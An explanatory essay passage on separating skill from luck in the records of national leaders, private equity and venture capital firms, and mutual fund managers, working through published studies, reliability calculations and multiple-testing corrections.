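How much a country's growth varies can matter more than how extreme a leader's record looks. Haiti's economy shrank by nearly 10% a year in the three years under Raoul Cédras, the general who took power in a coup in 1991, and his estimated effect on growth is the worst of any leader's. Chad's economy shrank even faster under Goukouni Oueddei, by 16% a year for three years, but growth there varied so much that Easterly and Pennings could not tell him from an average leader.

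Leaders of established democracies make up 27% of the sample but 36% of those who stand out, even though leaders differ more in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points compared with 1.04 in established democracies. This is because the yearly noise is 4.99 points in autocracies and only 2.62 in democracies. Ignoring country effects, a six-year record has a reliability of 0.31 for an autocrat and 0.49 for the leader of an established democracy.

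All of these estimates treat the leader as the only decision maker whose skill matters. Emílio Médici is on the good list for Brazil's boom of the early 1970s, though people often credit his finance minister, Delfim Netto. Advisors' effects on growth presumably vary less than leaders' effects. If their standard deviation were half as large, at 0.75 points, six years would give a reliability of only 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take about 178 years.

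### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler ask only whether leaders differ at all, and their test makes fewer assumptions about luck. They replace each year's growth with the average for the leader then in office and calculate r², the share of the variation in growth that those averages account for. r² is always above zero, because the averages also fit some of the luck. To find out how much, they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country many times, keeping the length of every term the same, and recalculate r² each time. If leaders differ, the true order should give a higher r² than almost all of the shuffled ones, because a shuffled term often mixes years that belonged to different leaders.

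Suppose a country has three years of growth data, with one leader in office for the first two years and another for the third. The only other possible order puts the second leader's single year first. If the leaders differ in their effect on growth, the first two years will tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the third, so the true order will usually fit the data better. If they don't differ, either order is equally likely to fit better. One small country provides too little data to show much, but data on a thousand leaders can show whether leaders generally differ.

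It is important to move each term as a block because a long boom makes neighbouring years look alike whoever is in charge, and moving whole terms preserves that similarity in the shuffled data. A simple fit can make leaders seem to matter when there is little evidence that they do. The terms of mayors of large American cities appear to account for 60.8% of the variation in employment growth, but shuffled terms account for 60.6%.

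| Leaders and outcome | r² with real terms | Average r² with shuffled terms | Share of shuffles that fit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.3% |
| US governors, income growth | 0.166 | 0.154 | 23.9% |
| US governors, state revenue | 0.432 | 0.152 | under 0.1% |
| US mayors, employment growth | 0.608 | 0.606 | 42.9% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 41.1% |
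| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 0.350 | 0.318 | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches (NBA), wins | 0.415 | 0.315 | under 0.1% |

*Selected results from Berry and Fowler. A small share in the last column is evidence that leaders differ.*

The test detected an effect of national leaders on economic growth. The evidence comes mainly from countries that were autocracies for at least part of the period. In countries that were always democracies, about half the shuffled orders of leaders fit better than the real order. Governors seem to affect how much money a state raises and possibly its crime rate, but the test found no effect on income or employment. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the six outcomes tested.

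The test for chief executives had plenty of data, covering nearly 600 large American companies, yet only one of nine measures of company behavior or performance, cash holdings, passed the usual 5% threshold. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Earlier studies typically reported large effects for chief executives, but Berry and Fowler argue that many of those findings reflected long runs of good or bad years at a company rather than the work of whoever was running it.

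A null result doesn't show that anyone could do the job. If boards all hire equally capable people, chief executives will differ little from one another, even though a person chosen at random might ruin the company.

Sports coaches were the clearest case. They affected how often their teams won in professional baseball and ice hockey, and in both professional and college basketball and American football. Their teams play dozens of opponents under the same rules, and everyone agrees on the goal.

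Berry and Fowler report that national leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points, in line with the study of deaths in office. These figures are inconsistent if variation means variance. Yearly growth in their data has a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so leader effects that explained 24% of the variance would have a standard deviation of √0.24 × 6.0, or 2.9 points. A standard deviation of 1.5 points would explain only about 6% of the variance, which is close to the 8% implied by Easterly and Pennings's simulations. The shuffling test doesn't depend on this conversion, so the evidence that leaders differ is unaffected.

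Berry and Fowler's test can also miss small effects. *Do leaders matter? Evidence from 56 years of US Governor successions* attributes about 5% of the variation in state economic growth between 1963 and 2019 to governors. This need not contradict the result for governors above, because Berry and Fowler's own simulations show that their test does not reliably detect effects as small as 5%.

### Knowing that skill exists without knowing who has it

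Economists can be confident that leaders differ and still be unable to name more than a few good ones, because the two tasks use the data differently. To measure how much leaders differ, Easterly and Pennings compare growth in pairs of years. Two years under the same leader share a leader effect and a country effect, while two years under different leaders of the same country share only the country effect. If growth is more alike on average in the first kind of pair, the difference must come from leaders. Luck has a large effect on any one pair, but it averages out over thousands of pairs.

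When a leader serves for six years, luck has only those six years to average out. An economist can use data on other leaders to estimate how much to shrink this leader's record, but not to tell whether this leader was lucky. More generally, researchers can often estimate the distribution of individual effects accurately even when they can't estimate each effect precisely (Hull and Kolesár 2026, *Shrink Responsibly*).

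Suppose again that there are no country effects and that every leader serves six years. If all leaders were equally skilled, luck alone would give their average growth rates a variance of 4.17. If leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance is 6.42. About 60 leaders would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power, assuming the size of the noise is known. Data on 6,000 leaders would measure the spread of skill very precisely, but each six-year record would still have a reliability of 0.35.

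Berry and Fowler found that no professional American football coach's record stood out from luck until the fifth season, when Paul Brown's did. Adam Walsh had the best first season of any coach, with the Rams in 1945. But when Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, at least one coach had a first season as good as Walsh's in 62% of them. Walsh's next season was poor, and he never coached professionally again.

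Bill Belichick's record is much harder to attribute to luck. He had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons by 2016, and his teams won about 18 percentage points more often than an average coach's would have against the same opponents. Since people only ask about Belichick because he did so well, the right comparison is with the luckiest coach in a simulated league. Only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach with such a good record over 17 seasons. A president who serves one four-year term has a shorter record than any coach needed to stand out, and that record covers only one economy.

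### Problems with growth as a record

Leaders who preside over growth tend to stay longer, which could make luck look like skill. Easterly and Pennings found that one percentage point less growth in a year raised the chance of a change of leader by half a percentage point. When they included this link in their simulations, the typical error of the best estimate stayed at about 1.28 points. Making the link ten times as strong increased the error by only 0.06 points. The link makes leaders with very long terms look more skilled than they are, but most leaders serve too briefly for this to matter much.

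The shuffling test has the same problem, which can bias it in either direction. Berry and Fowler consider a case in which leaders make no difference, each can serve two terms, and a bad first term ends a career. The test then finds leader effects too often if good terms are more common than bad ones, and too rarely if bad terms are more common. In simulations using the actual link between growth and turnover for national leaders, the test gave a false alarm 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Teams fire losing coaches much more readily, and the highest false-alarm rate for any coaching outcome was 8.5%. These simulations cover leaders who lose office because of poor results, but not leaders who take over at the bottom of a crisis and get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway.

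Poor data are a more serious problem. Easterly and Pennings cite evidence from satellite images of lights at night that autocracies overstate their growth. A ruler who inflates the figures every year can look skilled, unless the country's other rulers did the same. Repeating the analysis with an older edition of the growth data reduced the share of leaders who stood out from 6.8% to 3.7%. With World Bank figures the share was 6.6%, but the set of leaders who stood out changed again. Assuming that leaders affect growth only after a year's delay lowered the share to 5.1%, and several leaders with short terms no longer stood out. The evidence that few leaders stand out is therefore much stronger than the evidence for most of the individuals who do.

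Growth is also only one of the goals a leader may have, and skill at one task may not carry over to another. Jones and Olken found that inflation often changed after an autocrat died. They found no unusual change in wars, but wars are rare enough that they might have missed one. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) applied the shuffling test to earlier centuries. It found that European monarchs and their ministers had no substantial effect on economic growth, but that Roman emperors did affect the empire's borders, especially how well the empire defended them.

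Some of a leader's most important effects may also come after the leader has left office. This kind of analysis attributes each year's growth to whoever is in office at the time. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that this gives too little credit to leaders like Deng and Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. If Deng's reforms raised growth for decades, his successors get the credit for the growth after he left, which makes him look worse when economists compare him with other Chinese leaders.

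## Private equity and venture capital: results that come late and overlap

Judging leaders by growth figures can give successors credit for the effects of earlier leaders' reforms. Private equity has less of this problem, because each investment belongs to a fund and each fund to the firm that raised it. But a fund's final result takes about ten years, and a firm usually runs several funds at once.

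A private equity firm raises money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, and invests it mostly in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. Buyout funds take control of established companies and later sell them, while venture capital funds buy stakes in startups. Nobody knows a fund's final return until the managers have sold all its investments, but the firm raises its next fund before then. A firm that starts a fund every three years soon has three or four running at once, all going through the same booms and slumps.

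Strategic advice is similar, because the same events often affect several of an advisor's projects at once, and the leader has to decide whether to take the next recommendation before seeing how any of those projects turns out.

### One boom counted twice

Suppose a firm starts one fund in 1995 and another in 1998, and fills both with internet companies. The funds run side by side for seven years. If a boom lifts both, an investor who sees two good results in a row may conclude that the firm is skilled, although both came from the same boom.

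Economists used to test for skill in private equity by checking whether the return on a firm's last fund predicted the return on its next one. In 2005, Kaplan and Schoar found that it did. In *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (2017), Korteweg and Sørensen worked out how much of that pattern came from overlap between a firm's funds. They studied 1,924 funds that 831 firms had raised between 1969 and 2001, and left out any fund that still held investments. When two funds from the same venture or buyout firm overlapped, the overlap averaged 5.8 years.

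Their model splits a fund's return over its ten-year life into three parts:

ten-year return = 10 × firm effect + ten yearly shocks + fund luck

The firm effect is the same in every year and in every fund the firm raises, so it plays the role of skill. Each yearly shock hits all the funds that the firm has running that year. Fund luck affects one fund only. (Returns are in logarithms, so that yearly returns add up and extreme results have less influence.)

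Two funds from the same firm resemble each other partly because they share the firm effect and partly because they share some yearly shocks. If σ_γ² is the variance of the firm effect, σ_η² is the variance of a yearly shock, and the funds overlap for N years, their covariance is

100σ_γ² + Nσ_η²

Only the part of the covariance that comes from shared shocks grows with the overlap, so comparing pairs of funds with long and short overlaps separates it from the rest. For venture funds, the estimated covariance is 0.309 + 0.0386N, where N is the years of overlap. At 5.8 years, the covariance is 0.533, and shared shocks account for 42% of it. Across all types of fund and two versions of the model, shared shocks accounted for 26% to 62% of the covariance, with an average of 44%.

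A simpler check also suggests that overlap between funds makes performance look more persistent than it is. When Korteweg and Sørensen used all pairs of consecutive venture and buyout funds, an extra percentage point of annual return on one fund predicted an extra 0.16 points on the next. When they kept only pairs that didn't overlap, the figure fell to 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the second sample had only 207 observations, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The size of the overlap effect is also uncertain, because formal tests often failed to show that the model needs yearly shocks.

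| | Venture | Buyout | Other funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between firms | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Shocks shared by a firm's overlapping funds | 6% | 19% | 16% |
| Luck of the individual fund | 89% | 67% | 63% |
| Gap in expected annual return between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles | 7.4 points | 7.5 points | 6.6 points |

*The first three rows give shares of the variation in fund returns, calculated from the estimates of Korteweg and Sørensen after adjusting for the year each fund started. Other funds are mainly real estate funds and funds that invest in other funds.*

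The bottom row shows the gap between top- and bottom-quartile firms, roughly 7 to 8 points a year. An investor's $100 grows to $259 in ten years at 10% a year, but to $481 at 17%.

At least half of the venture and buyout firms had only one fund in the data. As with national leaders, many short records together can show how much skill varies but not who has it. In an example from Korteweg and Sørensen, each firm makes two investments, and the firms' underlying success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A firm that succeeds twice has only a 70% chance of being in the top third by skill.

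The firm effect is an imperfect measure of skill. It is measured after fees, so a skilled firm that charges more for its skill will look more ordinary. It also describes the firm, whose partners may leave, and the model assumes it never changes. Korteweg and Sørensen point out that this assumption makes the investor's task look easier, since changing skill is harder to learn about.

### How many funds it takes

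Lasting differences account for 5% of the variation between venture funds, so a one-fund record has a reliability of 0.05. Five funds that don't overlap raise it to 0.21, compared with 0.45 for five buyout funds. Korteweg and Sørensen also calculated how often a top-quartile record belongs to a firm with top-quartile expected returns. Picking firms at random would be right 25% of the time. Picking firms with top-quartile records over five past funds would be right 37% of the time for venture and 47% for buyout.

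Korteweg and Sorensen conclude that an investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify a top-quartile venture firm with reasonable certainty. In a 2014 draft, they put the number at 25 to 50. That standard of certainty is generous, because even after 50 funds, a firm with a top-quartile record would actually be a top-quartile firm only 53% of the time.

If a firm starts a fund every three years and each runs for ten, its 25th fund ends 82 years after the first one starts, and its 50th ends after 157 years. These figures are too low because the calculation behind the 25 funds assumes no overlap. Venture funds started three years apart share shocks, so an investor needs about 15% more of them for the same precision, which raises the range to roughly 94 to 181 years. Running the funds one after another would avoid the overlap, but 25 funds would then take 250 years. About 95% of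 venture firms in the data had five funds or fewer.

Overlap makes it harder to tell skill from luck, especially when each result depends less on luck specific to it. For buyout funds on the same three-year schedule, an investor would need about 50% more funds than if they didn't overlap. A government advisor whose projects all depend on one alliance is probably closer to the buyout case.

The results also depend on how performance is measured. When Korteweg and Sørensen replaced annual returns with the total money returned per dollar invested, lasting differences between firms accounted for 15% of the variation between venture funds instead of 5%. Venture firms were still the hardest kind to judge. The finding that few firms have nearly enough funds for an investor to judge them is more certain than the exact number needed.

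### When one company makes the record

Much of the noise in venture returns comes from a few enormous successes. An investor in a startup can lose no more than the original stake but can gain many times that amount, so returns have a heavy tail, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total. In Korteweg and Sørensen's data, the average venture fund returned 17.7% a year, while the median fund returned 8.6%. The gap was widest for early-stage funds, which had an average return of 23.7% and a median of 6.9%. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 2.3% of the variation in returns among these early-stage funds.

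Suppose that 4% of startups return 25 times the money invested and the rest return half of it. A portfolio of 40 startups with no winner loses half its value. With one winner it gains 11%, and with three it more than doubles. An average investor has about a 20% chance of finding no winner and a 21% chance of finding at least three.

A skilled investor who picks winners 6% of the time, 1.5 times the average rate, has an 8% chance of finding none in a portfolio of 40 startups and a 43% chance of finding three or more. Finding three or more therefore only doubles the odds that an investor is skilled. Telling this investor from an average one with 80% power would take about 680 startups, or 17 such portfolios.

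Startups can also succeed or fail together. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated portfolios of 40 startups, each with a 4% chance of becoming a very big success. Correlation between the startups raised the chance of having no such success from about 20% to 32%, although the expected number of successes stayed at 1.6. They had little data on private companies and took the strength of the correlation from models of bank loans, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

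In the worked example, no startup returns more than 25 times the investment. Real returns have no such limit, so their averages can take even longer to settle. Halving the typical error of an average usually takes four times as many results. If the chance of a return above x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many. An investor's average can then look stable for years before one company's return changes it sharply.

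### Portfolios drawn at random

With returns this uneven, some investors will have spectacular records even if nobody is skilled. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, estimated what those records would look like. They used data on 8,249 investors and 26,522 startups from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds. (The second number adds up the startups at three funding stages, so it probably counts some companies more than once.)

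The study compared each investor's portfolio with 1,000 random ones, built by replacing every startup the investor had chosen with one drawn at random from the same year, industry and region. For instance, an investor who backed three American health startups in 2016 was compared with random sets of three American health startups from that year. Without this matching, an investor who happened to be buying software companies in a good year would look skilled.

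The real portfolios closely resembled the random ones. They were no more likely to have an average multiple of five or more, and slightly less likely to do badly. About 18% contained no company that went on to raise more money, roughly two percentage points fewer than in the random draws.

Knicker and colleagues also compared the investors' portfolios with an equally large group of random ones, matching the best with the best, the second best with the second best, and so on. Even the top investors did no better than would be expected by chance at their rank, and most did somewhat worse.

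The measure of success is crude, however. Crunchbase listed how much money a startup raised but not what the company was worth, so the multiple is the size of the next funding round divided by the size of the current one. Suppose a startup sells 20% of itself for $5 million and later sells 10% for $10 million. The multiple is 2, but the company's value has risen from $25 million to $100 million, and the first investor's stake, now 18% of the company, is worth 3.6 times what it cost.

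A startup that raised no further money within three years counted as a zero. Most of these had probably failed, but some may have become profitable enough not to need another round. The data also didn't include how much each investor had put into each company, so an investor's smallest investment counted as much as the largest.

Every startup in the random draws had already attracted venture investors, so the test compares investors with one another and can't show whether they choose better than someone picking from all new companies. Because the draws are matched on year, industry and region, the test also can't detect skill at choosing those.

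Knicker and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the estimates from Korteweg and Sørensen either. If lasting differences account for 5% of the variation in venture returns, removing them would narrow the spread of results by only about 2.5%. A comparison of the overall distributions would need far more than 8,249 investors to detect such a small change reliably. Venture firms could therefore differ by 7 percentage points a year in expected returns and still produce a set of records that looks random. Knicker and colleagues warn against treating their result as proof that individual managers lack skill.

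### Where skill does show up

Institutions that invest in private equity funds have longer records than the firms that run the funds. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* (Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues, 2017) covers 27,283 investments by 1,209 of these institutions, an average of about 23 funds each. More institutions were consistently above or below the median than random allocation would produce.

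An institution that keeps reinvesting with the same firms holds overlapping funds, which could create some of this pattern without any skill. So Cavagnaro and colleagues also used an extended version of Korteweg and Sørensen's model to remove temporary shocks from each fund's return. An institution one standard deviation above average in skill earned an extra one to two percentage points a year overall, and an extra 2 to 4.5 points a year on venture funds. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* (Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues, 2016), used fewer than half as many investments and put the overall figure at about 3 points.

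The most successful firms often turn away new investors, so an institution with access to them might get good results without good judgment. But institutions' results also differed on first-time funds, which generally accept anyone willing to invest.

Results for individual companies, known as deals, offer a more detailed record of the firms themselves. In Brown, Fei and Robinson (2022), in *Portfolio Management in Private Equity*, the data cover 5,925 buyout deals. The firm's skill accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation between single deals, but for about 40% of the variation between whole funds. Averaging can explain the difference. A typical fund held about 12 deals, and if skill accounts for 5% of the variation in one deal and the rest is independent luck, the reliability of a 12-deal average is

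0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/12) = 0.39

This also shows why counting deals separately adds no evidence about a firm's average skill. Five funds of 12 deals have a combined reliability of 0.76 whether the investor treats them as five results, each with a reliability of 0.39, or as 60 results, each with a reliability of 0.05. Korteweg and Sørensen similarly argued that splitting returns into smaller pieces does not measure their average any better.

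Deal data also show when the firm bought and sold each company, so an economist can measure how much funds actually overlap instead of assuming that every fund lasts ten years. They show whether two funds owned the same company, whose success would otherwise count twice. An investor can also see whether a good return came from ten solid deals or one lucky one, and may be able to find out which partner was responsible for each deal.

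The 40% is much higher than the 14% that Korteweg and Sørensen found for buyout funds. Part of the gap arises because Brown and colleagues measured money returned per dollar invested, and on that measure the older data give 20% to 23%. The newer data also cover later funds, raised from 1999 to 2016. Buyout records may therefore be much more informative than venture records, though how much more is still unclear.

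A later study, *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?* by Juergens, Braun and Dong, also found large differences in skill. It estimated that the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 17% to 21% for funds and 23% to 26% for deals. These returns are before fees, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7 to 8 points above. Investors would still need many results to learn how skilled a firm is, because returns are noisy and investments overlap.

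Private equity managers have good reason to make their records less noisy, because a few unlucky deals can stop them from raising another fund. Brown and colleagues found that the largest investments in a fund tended to be the safest and had the lowest average returns. Government advisors have much less room to reduce noise, because they can't divide one war into a dozen smaller, independent ones.

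### Judging a fund before it ends

Investors rarely wait ten years to judge a fund. When a firm raises its next fund, they judge the current one by adding the money it has already paid out to the estimated value of the companies it still owns. The firm's managers largely supply those estimates.

*Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful these interim results are, using 2,337 American funds. A firm's past performance, measured by final results, predicted how its next fund performed, more strongly in venture capital than in buyouts. But investors must decide before the final results are known, and interim results were only moderately correlated with final ones. For buyout funds raised after 2000, ranking firms by interim results showed no significant differences in how their next funds eventually performed. For venture funds, interim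 results still had some predictive value, though less than before 2000.

Interim results that correlate only moderately with final results are weaker evidence of skill than they may seem. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and the interim result reflects skill only through the final one. Skill then explains only a quarter (0.5²) as much of the variation in interim results as in final results. For a venture fund, that reduces the reliability of one result from 0.05 to about 0.013. An investor who looks after five years instead of ten would need about four interim results to learn as much as from one final result.

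Managers also choose when to raise money, and Harris and colleagues found that firms tend to avoid doing so while their current fund is doing badly. Investors therefore see a disproportionate number of funds when their results look good, and some of these funds are only having a lucky start. This selection effect would remain even if managers valued every investment honestly. The valuations seem fairly good. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that after a few years they come close to what the remaining investments turn out to be worth, and that on average they are, if anything, too low.

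An investor who waits for final results may get an accurate but outdated estimate of how good a firm is. Korteweg and Sørensen used only finished funds to avoid interim valuations, so their 2017 paper covers no fund raised after 2001. The industry changed even within their data. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 11% of the variation among venture funds raised before 1997, but only 4% among those raised later.

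A government that judges advice by early signs can at least set the assessment dates in advance. If officials decide at the start of a ceasefire to assess it after six months and again after two years, the advisor can't wait for a quiet week to report success.

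## Fund managers: the best of thousands, and records that hide rare disasters

Mutual funds invest in shares and bonds on behalf of the public. Markets price most of these holdings every day, so a manager who has worked for a decade has about 2,500 daily results. Investors can also compare thousands of managers on the same scale. Even so, most managers' records are too short to show who is skilled.

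### Why daily results don't help

A fund's excess return is its return minus that of a benchmark, such as an index of the whole market. The information ratio is the average yearly excess return divided by its volatility, the standard deviation of excess returns from year to year. If a fund beats its benchmark by an average of 2.5 percentage points a year, and that excess return has a volatility of 5 points, its information ratio is 0.5, which professional investors usually consider good.

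If the luck in different years is independent, the average of T years has a standard error of the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average excess return by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the record is from zero. On average,

t = information ratio × √T

*Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) uses the same relation for the Sharpe ratio, which compares a fund with a safe asset instead of a benchmark. At a ratio of 0.5, the t-statistic averages 2 after 16 years, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. But bad luck will leave almost half of such managers below the threshold. For 80% power, the number of years is

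((1.96 + 0.842) / information ratio)² = (2.802 / 0.5)² = 31.4

The 1.96 replaces the 1.645 used earlier for advisors because the test is two-sided, so it can also identify managers who are worse than the benchmark.

| True information ratio | Years until the record averages two standard errors | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

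Using monthly results doesn't shorten the wait. Each month has a twelfth of the year's expected gain but 1/√12 of its volatility, so a yearly ratio of gain to volatility of 0.5 becomes a monthly ratio of 0.144. The investor needs 377 months, which is still 31 years. Frequent results give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return over a period depends only on the fund's starting and final values. If each month's luck carries over slightly into the next, with a correlation of 0.1, the wait grows to about 38 years.

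A government that grades an advisor's policy every week has the same problem. Fifty-two weekly grades of one sanctions campaign track its progress in more detail, but they are still mostly evidence about one campaign.

### The luckiest of 3,000

Investors seldom pick a manager first and then look at the record. They usually notice the manager because the record is good, which creates a selection effect. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a formula for the best result that luck alone would produce among N independent attempts, in standard errors above the average:

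(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(q) is the point on the normal curve with a share q of the area below it, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. On average, the luckiest of 10 unskilled managers will have a t-statistic of about 1.6, the luckiest of 100 about 2.5, and the luckiest of 3,000 about 3.6.

Over ten years, a t-statistic of 3.6 corresponds to an information ratio of 1.1. With a volatility of 5 points, the luckiest unskilled manager would therefore have beaten the benchmark by nearly 6 points a year. A good manager with a true information ratio of 0.5 would average a t-statistic of only 1.6 over the same period.

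Gençay applied the formula to AI systems that search past market data for trading strategies, with about 100 candidates per search. When a strategy had to beat what luck would produce, 36 of 37 searches found no acceptable strategy. Without that requirement, all 16 searches reported one. In both cases, the chosen strategies showed no clear profit on data the search hadn't used.

Skilled managers can be lucky too, so the best record may still belong to one of them, but it is hard to tell. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) simulated five-year records in which 5% of the funds had real skill, with an information ratio of 0.75, and the rest had none. The best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94, compared with 2.65 for the luckiest unskilled fund, but the highest return above benchmark usually belonged to an unskilled fund.

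### Estimating how much success is luck

Economists have used data on large sets of funds to estimate how many winners were just lucky. They measure performance by alpha, the average return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar risks would have earned. A manager with zero alpha after costs adds just enough to cover the fund's fees and trading costs.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 American share funds between 1984 and 2006. They first subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which created an imaginary history where every fund's true alpha was zero. They then drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated each fund's t-statistic. Using the same months for all the funds preserved their tendency to do well or badly together. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate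 what the ranking would look like if every fund's true alpha were zero.

| Position in the ranking of funds | t-statistic if every true alpha were zero | Actual, after costs | Actual, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

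*Selected results from Fama and French, using their three-factor benchmark, which adjusts for the market, company size and the difference between cheap and expensive shares.*

After costs, only about the top 3% of funds did as well as funds of the same rank in the zero-alpha simulations. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percentage points a year over their time in the data, but Fama and French concluded that most of them probably had negative true alphas. They expected a portfolio of the top 3% of past winners to do about as well in future as a cheap index fund.

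Before expenses, both ends of the ranking were more extreme than luck would produce, so some managers were better than others. Fama and French then added varying amounts of skill to the simulations until the results resembled the real ranking. A standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year fitted best, and values below 0.75 or above 1.75 fitted poorly. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4 points. Together these give a typical record a reliability of

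1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 0.12

Shrinkage reduces a manager's record of 5 points a year above the benchmark, before expenses, to an estimate of about 0.6 points. The average fund had been in the data for more than nine years.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated the share of skilled funds more directly. For each fund, they calculated a p-value, the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have a record at least as far from zero as that fund's, in either direction. Zero-alpha funds have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Funds with large positive or negative alphas should have p-values close to 0, so high p-values should come almost entirely from zero-alpha funds.

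Suppose that 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6, and that all 300 are zero-alpha funds. About 40% of zero-alpha funds should have p-values that high, so there are about 750 in total. With a two-sided 10% threshold, about 5% of the 750, or 37.5, will look significantly good by luck. If 56 funds look that good, about 18.5 of them are skilled, and the other two thirds are false discoveries. This proportion of false discoveries among the selected funds is called the false discovery rate, and *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026) still recommends it as a criterion for choosing funds.

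Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 American share funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that after costs, 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before expenses, the estimated share with positive alpha was 9.6%, so fees and other expenses absorbed most of what skilled managers added. The after-cost share had been higher in early 1990, at 14.4%.

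The method was still useful for choosing funds. Each year from 1980 to 2006, Barras and colleagues selected funds from the top of the ranking, with a stricter cutoff when they estimated that more of the winners were lucky. The resulting portfolio beat its benchmark by 1.45 percentage points a year after costs.

### Tests that miss skilled managers

A method may find few skilled funds because few exist or because it can't detect them. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argued that Barras and colleagues' method often fails to detect them. When a fund's alpha is modest and its returns are noisy, its p-value can easily be 0.7 or 0.8, so the method counts it as a zero-alpha fund. In simulations based on real fund data, the method misclassified 65% of funds whose true alphas were 2 points above or below zero, and 90% of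 those whose alphas were 1 point away.

Adding more funds doesn't correct this error. Longer records help, but Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that even 200 years of returns might not be enough. They also noticed that the original results from Barras and colleagues are hard to reconcile with one another. Expenses average about 1 percentage point a year, so if 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have had positive alpha before expenses, but Barras and colleagues had estimated about 10%.

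Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied in a paper with the same main title, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They extended the data to 2018 and found that the method misclassified 32% of funds with an alpha of 2 points. That is a large improvement, but the method still misses about a third of managers who would make a considerable difference to an investor's savings.

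Harvey and Liu found a similar weakness in Fama and French's test, which included funds with as little as eight months of returns. The test draws months at random, which can leave such a fund with very little data. The fund then sometimes gets an enormous t-statistic by luck, which raises the standard that real funds must beat. When 5% of funds were given an information ratio of 0.75 over five years, the test detected that some funds had skill in at most 15% of trials. Using only funds with complete records raised this to 22%.

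An earlier study, by Kosowski and colleagues in 2006, had found many more skilled managers, but Harvey and Liu showed that its method often found skill when there was none. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time actually gave them between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time. Using two corrected versions of Fama and French's test, Harvey and Liu concluded that the evidence for skill was somewhere between what the two studies had found.

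The low detection rate could be consistent with Fama and French's estimate of how much skill varies. They assumed that skill follows a normal curve across all funds, while Harvey and Liu looked for a small skilled group among many unskilled funds. If skill doesn't follow a normal curve, Fama and French's estimate of 1.25 points could be wrong.

A test can also account for how serious each kind of mistake is. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) bases the cutoff for selecting managers on how many skilled ones an investor is willing to miss for each unskilled one hired. A leader might likewise require stronger evidence of skill before giving an advisor control of a war than before inviting the same advisor to a meeting.

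### What recent data add

Recent studies have found more skill in some markets than in others. *Finding Real Skill in Bond Funds* (Huang, Lee and Rennie, 2025) applied a false-discovery method to 571 American bond funds from 1999 to 2016 and concluded that nearly a third of managers were skilled. *Bond vs. Equity Mutual Fund Performance Using False Discovery Rate (FDR)* (2026) also found that bond funds were more likely to outperform than share funds. We may likewise need different priors for advisors on different subjects.

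Oh and Patton (2026), in *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, studied American stock funds from 1999 to 2023 and divided alpha into two parts. "Efficiency" is how well a manager earns the extra return that comes with known types of risk, and "skill" is the part unrelated to those risks. Managers differed in both, but efficiency persisted more. Part of what looks like good stock picking may therefore be an ability to earn more from known risks.

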